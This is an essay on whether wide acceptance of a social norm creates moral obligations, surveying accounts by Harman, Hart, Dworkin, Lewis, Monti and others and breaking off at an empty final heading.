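# Whether wide acceptance of a norm creates moral obligations

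## Norms, conventions and the question of what they can require

People follow many rules that no legislature passed. They queue for buses, tip waiters, take their hats off in churches and wait for the chair's signal before speaking in a seminar, and most would feel some guilt if they didn't. Moral philosophers ask whether that guilt is ever justified, and whether wide acceptance of a rule can make breaking it wrong, not just unpopular.

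In *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, the philosopher Adam Lovett (2025) compares places with different conventions. At rush hour in London, when the first bus cannot hold everyone, people queue and board in order of arrival. In Rome they do not queue, and the quickest get the places. Lovett thinks that jumping the London queue is wrong, but he doubts that Romans do anything wrong by boarding in whatever order they can. Diners in New York tip about 20 per cent of the pretax bill, whether the restaurant is cheap or expensive and whether or not the waiter looks poorer than they are. Diners in Tokyo leave no tip, which seems innocent there but would seem wrong in New York. Lovett also compares families. Chinese aunts and uncles may press an unmarried relative in his thirties about his looks, career and prospects, while English ones who did so would owe him an apology.

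In each pair the act is the same and the visible difference is what people accept. Some of the verdicts are less secure than others. Lovett holds that even a 10 or 15 per cent tip in New York is wrong, sometimes seriously so, and many people who would never jump a queue will find that too strong. Acceptance also affects what people expect, what they have planned on and who loses when someone breaks the norm. Much of the philosophical dispute is over which of these differences accounts for the obligation.

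### The terms

A social norm, such as queueing in London, is a standard of behaviour that most members of a group accept, and that they know the others accept. Some social norms match the law, as traffic rules do, and some match moral principles that would hold anyway, as the norm against murder does. Many match neither. The existence of a norm does not show that it is good. Laura Valentini (2024) points out in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* that people in a slave society publicly accept the rules of slavery, but those rules have no moral validity.

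Accepting a norm means believing that people ought to follow it, and being disposed to follow it and to hold others to it. Valentini's definition is similar, pairing the belief with a robust intention that the standard should govern everyone's behaviour. She requires the belief because blame would be insincere without it. People might all scold queue-jumpers while none of them thought queue-jumping wrong, each mistakenly supposing that the others did, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. She requires an intention because a wish is too weak. Many people would like stricter environmental standards to prevail, but their wishing has not produced the norms. She does not require perfect compliance, because someone who jumps a queue out of distraction and then feels guilty about it has still accepted the norm. The intention has to be robust because one that vanished whenever a person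 was at the back of the line would probably not sustain a queuing norm.

A convention is a social norm or regularity that could have been different and that people follow partly because others do. Lopez-Lorenzo (2016), in *Moralized Conventions in Law*, contrasts the fact that the British drive on the left with the fact that nearly all of them refrain from torture. If everyone in Britain drove on the right, a British driver would have reason to do the same. But people would have the same reason not to torture even in a country where most others did.

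Andrei Marmor's definition, which Michael Giudice reproduces in a review of Marmor's *Social Conventions*, makes the idea exact. A rule R is a convention in a population when three conditions hold:

1. The population normally follows R in certain circumstances.
2. Its members have some reason, A, to follow R in those circumstances.
3. There is another rule, S, such that if they had followed S instead, A would have been reason enough to follow S, at least partly because S was then the general practice. Following both at once is impossible or pointless.

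David Lewis's theory of conventions concentrates on cases where people need to coordinate, such as driving on the same side of the road. The norm against murder fails the third condition, so it is a social norm but not a convention. A fashion in shoes meets it, although nobody thinks that anyone ought to wear them. Philosophers use the term "convention" differently. Ezequiel Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, counts a practice as a "social convention" only if people also hold one another accountable for following it, so all his conventions are social norms.

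On Monti's account, a person is obligated to do something when others can appropriately demand it of her, and blame her if she fails to do it without justification or excuse. An obligation is therefore more than a good reason. A hiker has good reason to carry a map, but strangers cannot appropriately blame her if she leaves it at home.

Pro tanto obligations, which have real weight but can be outweighed, matter throughout the subject. For example, a doctor is right to push through a bus queue to reach a passenger whose heart is failing. The doctor still has a pro tanto obligation to respect the queue, and that obligation would have been decisive if the passenger had only dropped a glove.

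A directed obligation is one that a person owes to someone in particular, and breaking it wrongs that person. Lovett observes that a queue-jumper especially wrongs the people in the queue. They are entitled to resent him, and he owes the apology to them, even though many Londoners who aren't at the bus stop may care about queuing just as much. Anyone who thinks that norms create obligations has to explain why the people in the queue are the ones with the complaint.

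### Habits, beliefs, norms and undertakings

It can be hard for an outsider to tell a norm from other things that many people do or think. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Cristina Bicchieri offers a way to sort them, for people who want to change harmful practices and need to know what sustains them. The test is to ask what a person would do if most of the people who matter to her did something else.

People put up umbrellas in the rain to stay dry, not because others do. Someone who dislikes getting wet would keep using an umbrella even if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri calls this kind of shared habit a custom. When she was teaching at Carnegie Mellon University, some computing students walked through the snow in shorts and flip-flops, but most people there stared at them and kept wearing coats.

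A widely shared belief about how one ought to act can also exist without a norm. Everyone in an office may privately think that meetings ought to start on time, while no one knows that the others agree and no one complains when they start late. Conversely, a norm can exist without the shared belief. Bicchieri describes families who would rather keep a young daughter at school but marry her off because they expect other families to do so and to think badly of those who refuse. According to research she cites, people's beliefs about what others approve of predict behaviour much better than their general attitudes, which predict it poorly.

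When someone breaches an accepted norm, others complain and feel entitled to do so. Bicchieri recalls an experiment in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent his students to push into lines at ticket counters. In more than half of the cases people objected strongly, with anything from dirty looks to shoves. The sense of entitlement can depend on fine distinctions, as an example Bicchieri uses in class shows. In one version, a stranger pays the first person in a cinema line to let him in ahead of her. Everyone behind them must then wait for one more person, and Bicchieri's students are outraged. In the other version, the last person in the line pays the first to swap places, so nobody else waits longer. Many people still dislike the deal, but they do not usually feel they have a right to object.

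For Bicchieri, a social norm exists when people prefer to comply on condition that they believe most others comply and most others think they ought to. Those beliefs can be false, so a rule that everyone privately rejects can still be a social norm. Valentini regards such a case as in some sense the illusion of a norm. If acceptance is what creates obligations, her usage is the one to follow, because people in such a case mistakenly believe that others accept the rule.

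Someone who makes an explicit promise takes on an obligation to the person promised, regardless of how other people treat their own promises. John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, gives the example of Jones saying to Smith "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars", and takes the commitment to be what separates a promise from a statement of intention. A norm differs from a promise because, if it binds at all, it binds people who never agreed to anything. The distinction is not perfectly clean. Seana Shiffrin describes, in order to resist it, a conventionalist position on which promises themselves get their force from a duty about the proper use of a social practice, such as the duty not to free-ride on it.

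AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, which are public undertakings that no law requires them to make, appear to be promises. Whether the industry has also come to accept a norm is a separate question, and the number of signatures does not settle it.

### The question, and the gap between "is" and "ought"

The philosophical question has three parts. Does wide acceptance of a norm ever create a moral obligation? If so, why? And what other conditions must be met, such as whether the norm is just or useful, or whether the person has benefited from it or agreed to it?

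The duty that needs explaining is a duty to do the very thing a norm requires, which a person has because the norm exists. Monti finds such a duty perplexing, and it is. People who share a norm treat one another as if they had an obligation, and it is odd that being treated this way should give them one. Some other duties depend on a norm but are not relevant here. Monti imagines a society with a convention of returning slaves to their supposed owners. A man there whose friend Joe has escaped has a duty to tell nobody where Joe is, partly because people who knew would probably follow the convention and hand Joe back. His duty depends on the convention, but the convention does not require him to keep Joe's location secret.

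In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume observed that moral writers move from sentences joined by "is" to sentences joined by "ought" without remarking on the change, a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". Scholars disagree about what he meant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. The dominant reading in the twentieth century was that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, a thesis that R. M. Hare and others call Hume's Law. Some interpreters think he meant only that people could not first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. Hume's Law has defenders regardless of whether Hume held it.

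Acceptance falls squarely on the factual side. Antony Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, quotes Karl Popper on just this case: it is a sociological fact that most people agree with the norm against stealing, but the norm itself is not a fact, and no description of facts will yield it. An anthropologist can report that Londoners think everyone ought to queue without committing herself on whether anyone ought to. Ortega García (2016), writing about the foundations of law, remarks that the attitude of acceptance, however complex, "is still a fact". So the following argument does not go through:

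1. Most people in London accept that passengers ought to queue.
2. Ana is a passenger in London.
3. Therefore Ana ought to queue.

The inference from "most members of a group accept a norm" to "anyone to whom the norm applies ought to comply" lacks a moral premise, such as "if most members of a group accept a norm, and conditions K hold, then anyone to whom the norm applies ought to comply". Valentini frames her inquiry as a search for such a premise. Lopez-Lorenzo gives the simple example of driving, where the value of human life makes it matter that everyone else keeps left. The need for a moral premise does not count against acceptance in particular, because "the child is drowning" does not entail "you ought to pull her out" without one either, yet the drowning is still relevant to what you ought to do.

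Searle denies that there is always a gap between facts and obligations. He starts from the fact that Jones uttered the words of a promise, and reasons that Jones promised, so he placed himself under an obligation, so he is under one, so he ought to pay. Each step, he says, needs only facts about the circumstances, definitions, and the proviso that other things are equal. Flew replies that one could describe Jones as having done what people who accept the institution call promising, without endorsing anything. On Flew's view, the "ought" enters when a speaker uses the word "promise" without that reservation. Searle had anticipated a version of this reply, and he answers that the possibility of a detached reading does not invalidate the literal one. Even if Searle is right, his derivation does little to establish an obligation to queue, because it begins with words that Jones himself spoke,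 and Ana has said nothing.

### The main positions

Most accounts of the missing premise can explain why people in London have a reason to queue. They differ on unjust norms, dissenters, and standards that people profess more widely than they accept. On the boldest view, acceptance is enough to create an obligation. Once the members of a group hold one another to a standard, which is roughly what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a social rule to involve, each member is obliged to meet it. On a triggering account, acceptance only changes the circumstances, so that a duty people already had, such as not endangering others, now requires a particular act, such as keeping left.

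Defenders of the principle of fair play, including Hart and John Rawls, argue that under certain conditions, people who benefit when others restrain themselves by following rules owe them the same restraint. Lovett does not require that people benefit, and argues that they should do their fair share to uphold norms that help them meet their collective duties. T. M. Scanlon argues that when an activity needs some principle to govern it, and there are several adequate ones that no one could reasonably reject, it is wrong to violate the one the community generally accepts.

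Other philosophers look for the source of obligation in a promise or in what Margaret Gilbert calls a joint commitment, which several parties make together and none can cancel alone. Valentini appeals to agency respect, the respect we owe to people's authentic and permissible commitments, including their commitments to norms. Monti argues that, under certain conditions, people are accountable for following a convention because they hold one another accountable for doing so.

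## The view that acceptance is enough

Pushing ahead is wrong at a London bus stop but not at a Roman one, and the simplest explanation is that Londoners accept a norm of queuing and Romans do not. This fits the way people argue, since they usually tell a queue-jumper "there's a queue" and seldom mention efficiency. Anyone who wants a deeper principle also has to say where that principle gets its authority. If they answer that people accept it, they concede that acceptance is enough.

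Some things exist because people accept them. A banknote, for example, is money only while people treat it as money. In *Can Legal Obligations Arise From Mere Social Facts?*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Enrique Benjamin R. Fernando III argues that law is similar. In his view, when people jointly recognise a legislature's votes as law, they commit themselves much as they would by promising, and so they have reason to obey. He compares them to friends who plan a holiday on the understanding that if one drops out, all will. The friends do have a reason to stick to the plan, but it seems to come from their dependence on one another. Fernando also relies on the peace and order that law makes possible. It is hard to see why shared acceptance should bind anyone without that dependence or those benefits.

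### Harman's implicit agreement

Gilbert Harman's "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), later published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), gives a more radical defence that does not rely on such help. Harman thinks that an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement and not another, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it is wrong apart from any agreement. Similarly, a dog can be large for a chihuahua and small for a dog, and there is no further question of whether it is simply large.

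The agreement exists when each member of a group intends to keep to certain principles, on the understanding that the others intend to as well. Nobody has to say anything or remember agreeing, and a settled habit counts as an intention. People reach such an agreement by adjusting to one another, and it lasts as long as they have these intentions. Harman does not distinguish moral agreements from those about traffic or etiquette, because the difference does not matter to his thesis.

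Harman applies the thesis only to what he calls inner judgments, such as "she ought to do it" or "it was wrong of him to do it". These imply that the person has reasons to act and that the speaker endorses those reasons. He writes this "ought" as a four-term relation, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, D is the course of action that the best reasons support for A. He then proposes that the attitudes M are intentions to keep an agreement, and that the speaker, the agent and the audience normally share these intentions.

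One of Harman's examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, and whose job today is to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt. We can call the man a criminal and send the police after him. But Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because nothing we care about gives him any reason to stop. The argument assumes, as Harman says, that a person's reasons must come from his own goals, desires or intentions. Kantians will reject that assumption, because they hold that reason itself can motivate.

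In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Loren Lomasky gives a different explanation of what is odd about the gangster. Telling a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian is senseless because a car cannot respond to reasons, but the gangster can. If someone told him that he ought to kill Ortcutt because that is his job, he would understand and agree. If that sentence makes sense, its denial should too. Lomasky concludes that lecturing the gangster is pointless, but that what he is told may still be true. This seems right. A driver who cannot hear us may still have done something wrong, even though shouting at him is pointless.

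Harman's main positive argument concerns the duties not to harm and to help. Most people believe that a doctor may not cut up one patient and use the organs to save five others, although doctors have a duty to save as many patients as they can. Harman finds this puzzling if morality grows out of sympathy, since sympathy would seem to favour the five. He suggests that morality grew out of tacit bargaining among people with unequal power and wealth. Everyone gains if all refrain from harming one another, but a strong duty of mutual aid would mostly benefit the poor and weak, while the rich and strong would supply most of the help. The likely compromise is a strict duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help.

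Harman's explanation is ingenious, but the bargaining might not produce that result. Lomasky asks why self-interested rich people would accept even a weak duty of charity. He also reports an objection by Christopher New, who imagines a strong but poor person and a weak but rich one. The strong person has little to fear and could take the other's property, so he has no reason to agree to a ban on harm. Lomasky adds that a theory of natural rights explains the same pattern without any bargain, because harming someone interferes with a life that is hers to lead. Explaining a belief is also different from justifying it, and Harman himself says that he is not endorsing this feature of our morality by explaining it.

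If Harman is right, no moral premise is needed to connect acceptance with obligation. To agree, in his sense, is to intend to do one's part, and anyone who intends that is already motivated, so people who ask why they should keep the agreement have misunderstood what agreeing is. But this works only for people who share the intention. If Ana, the passenger in London, has never cared about queues, then on Harman's account other Londoners' acceptance gives her no obligation, because she is not part of the agreement. He even rejects as inconsistent a kind of relativism on which everyone, everywhere, ought to follow the principles of their own group. So although Harman comes closest of any philosopher to saying that acceptance is enough, he does not think a group's acceptance binds people who do not share it.

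### Reformers and slaveholders

If acceptance determines what is right, anyone who condemns an accepted practice must be mistaken until she has persuaded most people. For example, abolitionists would have been wrong about slavery as long as most people accepted it.

Harman answers by describing two societies with hereditary slavery. In the first, everyone, including the slaves, accepts slavery, but people also accept principles which, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. Someone who exposes the myth can truly say, in terms of the society's existing agreement, that the owners ought to free their slaves and that the slaves need not obey. Many real reformers have argued this way, from principles their opponents already professed.

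This reply defends the reformer by giving up the simple view. It implies that the norm of slavery obliges nobody in the first society, even though everyone there accepts it. On this reply, obligations depend on the whole set of things people accept, once they have made it coherent, and even a very widely accepted norm may not be part of that coherent set.

In the second society, nothing in the agreement counts against slavery. Harman says we may call this society unjust and its slavery bad, but that it would be out of place to say its slaveholders acted wrongly in keeping slaves. He thinks such a society is unlikely, because treating people differently according to whether they were born slave or free is arbitrary, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. He grants that habit and self-interest could be stronger than that pressure. The owners might then have no reason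 to change until the slaves organised and threatened to rebel, which would make it rational to agree on new terms that included the slaves.

That may well be how some moralities have changed. But it explains poorly how the slaves were wronged, since slaves too frightened or too few to rebel were wronged just as much. Most later accounts avoid this problem by holding that a norm has no force if it fails some independent moral test.

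### Whether people judge this way

Harman's thesis is partly about what people mean when they call something wrong, so it matters how they make that judgment. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues gave children examples of rule-breaking. Some involved a victim, such as pushing another child off a swing, and others did not, such as talking in class without being called on. The researchers asked the children whether each act was wrong and how serious it was. They also asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in other places, and why.

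According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies in this tradition have found that preschool children can make moral judgments of this kind. Three-year-olds think hitting is wrong even if teachers allow it, because it hurts, but they think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. If these children believed that acts are wrong only when they break a rule or lack permission, they would think hitting was fine when teachers allowed it.

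People do not draw the line between moral and conventional rules in the same place everywhere. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) cites a study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who gave most of the answers that researchers classify as moral even when asked about first names and mixed-sex bathing. Kelly and colleagues also suspected that the results about harm depended on the examples, because researchers had used only schoolyard harms, even when testing imprisoned murderers.

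Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults online and randomly assigned each of them to one of nine pairs of scenarios, in one of two orders. Participants read the first scenario, answered whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. They then did the same for a version that changed the time, the place or what the authorities permitted. Six of the pairs varied permission, with these results:

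| Act | Said it was OK when permitted | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in commando training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission affected participants' judgments in every case, which counts against the view that people always treat harm as wrong whatever the authorities decide. But in four of the six cases, most participants condemned the act even when the authorities allowed it. The people who changed their answer also may not have thought that permission makes harm acceptable. A teacher who spanks a pupil after her principal has told her not to is also disobeying the principal, and someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking could still object to the disobedience.

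The pair of scenarios closest to the question of acceptance concerned a ship's officer who gives a drunken sailor five lashes. One version is set in 2004 and the other 300 years ago, when no law prohibited whipping and almost everyone thought it appropriate. About 90 per cent said the modern whipping was not OK, while about half said the earlier one was OK. Another pair tested Harman's conjecture that people do not extend their condemnation of slavery to distant societies. The effect was small, with 11 per cent saying slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent saying it was OK in the American South. The order of the two versions also affected the answers in all but three scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues were unsure why.

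Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza repeated five of the comparisons with similar methods. Stich, Fessler and Kelly compare the results in *On the Morality of Harm*. The replication produced almost exactly the same findings on commando training and prisoner abuse. In the original study, 41 per cent of participants condemned the modern whipping and approved the old one, but in the replication only 16 per cent did. For slavery the figure fell from 5 per cent to zero. The two teams agree that some people answer this way but disagree about why. Sousa and colleagues propose that people who condemn a harmful act as unjust, or as a violation of rights, will condemn it whatever the time, place or authority.

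Even the 16 per cent may not believe that acceptance made whipping right. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* suggests that they may be excusing an officer who sincerely followed the morality of his day. People may also imagine good reasons for a harsh practice when they hear that others approved of it. To make such reasons harder to imagine, a later study in Seoul and Los Angeles, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, used plain wrongs such as theft and unprovoked battery. Participants still tended to be more lenient when the act was far away, long ago or approved by local authorities, but they too may have imagined excuses.

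Studies like these can test claims about what people mean by "wrong", and they provide evidence against the idea that people treat every wrong as a breach of an accepted rule. But they cannot show whether acceptance creates obligations, because most people could be mistaken about that, as most people in a slave society were about slavery.

### Hart's social rules

Another argument for the simple view starts from H. L. A. Hart's account of social rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). On Hart's "practice theory", the men in a congregation have a rule about removing their hats on entering church if they regularly do it, criticise those who don't, and regard the pattern as a standard for themselves and one another. *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance* (Perry 2012) summarises the practice as having an outward side, which is behaviour, and an inward side, which is an attitude. Members of the congregation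 appeal to the rule as their own standard, whereas a visiting sociologist only reports it.

Hart was explaining what it is for a group to have a rule, not claiming that anyone is morally bound to follow it. He later described his account of law as morally neutral, with no aim of justifying anything. A criminal gang can have rules in his sense. Hart's account supports the view that acceptance is enough only if one adds that when a group has a rule imposing a duty, its members really have that duty.

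Joseph Raz objected that Hart's conditions do not distinguish a rule from a widely accepted reason. Suppose that nearly everyone in an office backs up their files, tells off colleagues who forget, and thinks they all should make backups. This meets Hart's conditions, but the staff may see backing up only as good sense and have no rule about it. In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz (1999) takes a rule to involve both a reason to do something and an "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain competing reasons. If the office had a rule, a busy employee would be expected to ignore the bother of making a backup rather than weigh it against the risk of losing her work. So if Raz is right, most people in a group can favour some conduct, and complain when others fall short, without having a norm that requires it.

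### Dworkin's objections

Ronald Dworkin read Hart as making the stronger claim that it is part of the concept of a duty that social rules create duties. Whether or not this reading is fair to Hart, the objections in *Social Rules and Legal Theory* (1972), which Dworkin reprinted in *Taking Rights Seriously*, apply to anyone who makes that claim.

Dworkin begins with a vegetarian who says that nobody has the right to kill animals for food. The vegetarian knows that no social rule forbids it, and that is his complaint. A defender of the theory might reply that the vegetarian means there ought to be such a rule. But the vegetarian thinks people already have the duty, and he offers that duty as a reason for adopting the rule. Dworkin then considers duties that a community does recognise. Its members may all agree that lying is wrong but, as with torture, not count their agreement among their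 grounds for thinking so. He calls this concurrent morality, and contrasts it with conventional morality, in which the shared practice is an essential part of the grounds.

These two cases show that some duties do not depend on acceptance, but acceptance could still be enough to create others. An obligation to queue, for example, could come from acceptance even if the duty not to lie does not.

Dworkin's next case, about baby boys in bonnets, falls within conventional morality. Everyone in the congregation agrees that men must take off their hats in church, and that they would have no such duty without the practice. Half think a baby boy's bonnet must come off too, and half do not. Each side thinks it is right about what the duty requires, but if the practice makes the rule, there is no rule about babies for either side to be right about. The congregation could describe the same practice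 by saying "men must not wear hats in church" or by saying that only women may cover their heads there, so theuncertainty can't be explained as a disagreement over whether "men" includes babies.

Harman's partial answer is that an agreement in intentions can have implications that nobody has worked out, just as members of an orchestra can recognise a breach of their shared understanding without being able to state that understanding in full. If the churchgoers all take off their hats to show respect, they may be able to work out whether a bonnet shows disrespect. If their agreement does not extend that far, their acceptance of the norm leaves open whether it covers bonnets.

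Someone could retreat to the claim that acceptance settles the minimum, so that grown men at least must take off their hats. Dworkin also rejects this version, which directly tests whether acceptance is sufficient. He says people generally recognise that a practice imposes no duty if it is pointless or conflicts in principle with other moral requirements. When men were expected to show women certain formal courtesies, most people believed that women had a right to them. Someone who found the courtesies insulting would have said that the practice created no duty, whatever others thought.

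Dworkin thinks a practice can help justify a duty without constituting it. Once the men in a congregation regularly take off their hats, keeping a hat on gives offence, and people expect bare heads. Those are good grounds for saying that a man ought to take his hat off, and people who disagree about whether the duty covers baby boys are disagreeing about how far those grounds extend. But the grounds have moral weight only if people already have some reason not to give offence or disappoint one another's expectations.

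## The view that acceptance only changes the circumstances

When a grocer raises the price of milk, her customers acquire a reason to buy less of it. They already had a reason to save money, and at the new price buying less milk is a way to do that. David Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, calls this triggering. Someone changes the ordinary facts so that an existing reason now applies to a particular act. In the same way, a pedestrian who steps into the road gives an approaching driver a reason to brake.

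On a triggering account, acceptance of a norm only changes the circumstances to which an existing duty applies. Because Londoners accept a norm of queuing, people at a London bus stop plan on boarding in turn, and someone loses out when a latecomer pushes in. A duty that everyone already had, perhaps a duty not to wreck other people's reasonable plans, then requires passengers to queue. Dworkin's explanation of why men should take off their hats in church similarly relied on people already having some reason not to give offence. Defenders of the account agree that Londoners ought to queue, and that they would have no such duty if nobody else queued, but deny that acceptance creates a new kind of obligation.

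### The Standard Model

Mark Schroeder's *Cudworth and Normative Explanations* (2005) describes the pattern of explanation behind this view. In his example, a poetry teacher has told a student, Rachel, to spend an hour every morning writing about whatever she is thinking about. On Monday she is thinking about feather pillows, so she ought to write about them, and on Thursday she ought to write about Phil's smile for the same reason. Thinking about pillows does not normally oblige anyone to write about them. It obliges Rachel because of the assignment, which applies every day whatever is on her mind.

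Schroeder calls this pattern the Standard Model. An explanation of the form "X ought to do A because of fact P" follows the model when:

1. there is some further action, B, that X ought to do;
2. X ought to do B, and not just because of P;
3. P explains why doing A is a way of doing B.

Monti applies the model to a convention against driving on the left. The convention leads other drivers to keep right, so anyone who drives on the left puts lives at risk. Drivers had a duty not to put lives at risk before there was any convention, and keeping off the left is now a way to fulfil it. The man who hides his friend Joe from slave-catchers has a duty with the same structure. He ought to help Joe escape, and because people follow a convention of returning slaves, keeping quiet is a way to help. On a triggering account, both duties have the same type of explanation, even though the driver's matches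 the convention and the friend's defies it, so there is nothing special about duties that happen to match.

A convention can also fit the model without causing anything. Monti imagines one that everyone understands as the formal way of honouring the President. Anyone who has a reason to honour her then has a reason to follow it, because following it is honouring her. He reserves "triggering" for the causal cases, but in both kinds the convention only gives people a new way to do something they had reason to do anyway.

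According to Schroeder, this model underlies an argument that the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth made against the theory that all obligations come from God's commands. Cudworth held that a command obliges only those who already ought to obey whoever gives it, and that a further command to obey could not create that prior duty. The same reasoning applies to the view that all obligations come from acceptance. Suppose a group accepts a norm that its members ought to follow accepted norms. This norm is redundant if accepted norms were already binding, and it is not binding itself if they were not.

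Monti turns the model into a challenge to anyone who thinks that conventions create obligations of their own:

1. A "weakly conventional" obligation is an obligation to do what a convention requires, which someone has because of that convention.
2. A "genuinely conventional" obligation is a weakly conventional one whose explanation does not follow the Standard Model.
3. Only reasons for doing something can ground an obligation to do it. So conventions can change people's obligations only by changing their reasons.
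4. Conventions can change people's reasons only in the way that the Standard Model describes.
5. So conventions can change people's obligations only in that way.
6. So there are weakly conventional obligations, but no genuinely conventional ones.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 3 or step 4. Schroeder gives some grounds for doubting step 4. Few explanations outside ethics follow the Standard Model. If Marcus is in Milwaukee, that explains why he is north of Chicago, and we do not need to find some other place that he is north of. Cudworth's argument also seems to rule out too much, because it works equally well against theories that trace every obligation to self-interest, or to what would do the most good. Monti first challenges step 3. On his view, the practice of holding one another accountable can make a demand appropriate without first giving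 anyone a reason to comply.

Whether or not the challenge succeeds in general, many obligations seem to work as the Standard Model describes. Philosophers have mostly discussed two ways conventions trigger such obligations, by helping people coordinate and by leading people to rely on one another.

### Coordination

In *Convention*, David Lewis (1969) recalls that local telephone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, his hometown, used to cut off without warning after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because the line would be busy if both rang. Residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller would ring back. A rule that the other person should ring back, or the older of the two, would have worked nearly as well. Each person followed the rule because she expected the other to, so nobody had to agree to it. Every restored call gave people more reason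 to expect the same next time.

Lewis's framework is still the received view of what conventions are, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his full definition. A regularity R is a convention in a population, for some recurring situation, when the following things are true and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

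1. All the members follow R.
2. Each of them expects the rest to follow it.
3. Their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same.
4. Each prefers that they all follow R, provided that no more than one of them fails to.
5. There is an alternative, R′, that no one could follow at the same time as R, and each would prefer that they all followed R′, provided that no more than one of them failed to.

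Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions. The definition does not mention blame or what anyone ought to do, so a population can have a convention in his sense without having a social norm.

A simple game shows how such a convention can keep people following a rule that none of them would have chosen. Suppose the traders in a town meet in pairs, and each has to decide beforehand whether to bring scales marked in system A or system B. If both bring A, each gains 1. If both bring B, each gains 2, because system B is more convenient. If their scales don't match, the deal falls through and neither gains anything. In each cell of the table, the first number is your gain and the second is the other trader's.

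| | Other trader brings A | Other trader brings B |
|---|---|---|
| You bring A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You bring B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the share of other traders who bring A, and suppose that you are equally likely to meet any of them. Bringing A earns you *p* on average, and bringing B earns you 2(1 − *p*). So A is better when *p* > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is more than two thirds. If 90 per cent of the others bring A, you will average 0.9 by bringing A and only 0.2 by bringing B. Everyone would be better off if the whole town used B, and everyone may know this, but no one gains by switching to B until more than a third of the others have done so.

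Both "everyone uses A" and "everyone uses B" meet Lewis's definition, and he gives examples of inferior conventions that last. Hunters who each go off to catch rabbits would eat better if they all hunted stag together, but anyone who hunts stag alone will get nothing. Traders may keep accepting bulky or perishable money because refusing it would be even less convenient.

These reasons are so far self-interested, but they become moral because mismatches also hurt other people. A trader who switches to B when 90 per cent of the town uses A spoils the deal for nine out of ten of the people she meets. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms for roughly this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument is that conforming to a convention satisfies both your own preferences and other people's, and that other things being equal you ought to do what satisfies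 both. Margaret Gilbert replies that this shows only a tendency, since people could in principle follow such a convention without regarding it as a norm. Her reply is a problem for the view that conventions are normative by nature, but not for the triggering account, which holds that the "ought" comes from a duty people already had.

An obligation that arises this way is only as strong as the duty behind it. It is serious on the roads, where a mismatch can kill someone, and slight on the telephone. It also gives people no reason to defend the convention. The traders ought to bring A to market for now, but they can campaign for B, and if they all agreed to change on the first of May, they ought to bring B from that day. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Swedes' duty not to endanger one another stayed the same, but it now required them to keep right.

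### Reliance

Lewis describes four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood. They agree that Morgan will look to the north, Jones to the east, Owen to the south and Griffith to the west. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and Morgan's place has gone to Thomas, who never heard of it. Each of them still sets off in his own direction, because that way he has the ground to himself. If Thomas went south without telling anyone, Owen would probably come back with very little wood. Owen would then have a reasonable complaint, even though Thomas had broken no promise.

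Monti explains how such reliance can trigger an obligation. A convention leads people to expect that others will follow it, and they make plans that will turn out badly if others do not. Someone who then departs from the convention harms them, and everyone already has a duty not to harm others. For example, a woman who has to collect her son by six may get to the bus stop ten minutes early to be near the front of the queue. Anyone who pushes in ahead of her may make her miss the bus, and has certainly wasted some of those ten minutes, which she would have spent differently in Rome. This also helps explain why a queue-jumper wrongs the people at the stop and not Londoners in general, because he has upset the plans of the people at the stop.

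Not all reliance creates an obligation. If I set my watch by the time my neighbour walks his dog, and I miss a train because he sleeps in, he has not wronged me. Monti says that the expectation has to be reasonable or justified in some sense, but it is hard to say which. If a well-founded prediction is enough, I was justified in relying on my neighbour, who has walked his dog at seven every day for years. If people have to be entitled to the behaviour they expect, the explanation is circular, because it assumes the obligation it is meant to explain.

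A better answer depends on how the expectation arose. My neighbour didn't encourage me to rely on him and didn't know that I did. Londoners know that others plan around the queue, and they encourage this whenever they complain about someone who pushes in. They have let other people arrange their evenings on that basis, so they can't reasonably treat it as no concern of theirs when the arrangements fail. This is less than a promise, but it gives people a better claim than the accuracy of their predictions does, and it doesn't assume that anyone was already obliged to queue.

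### Mere habits and advance warnings

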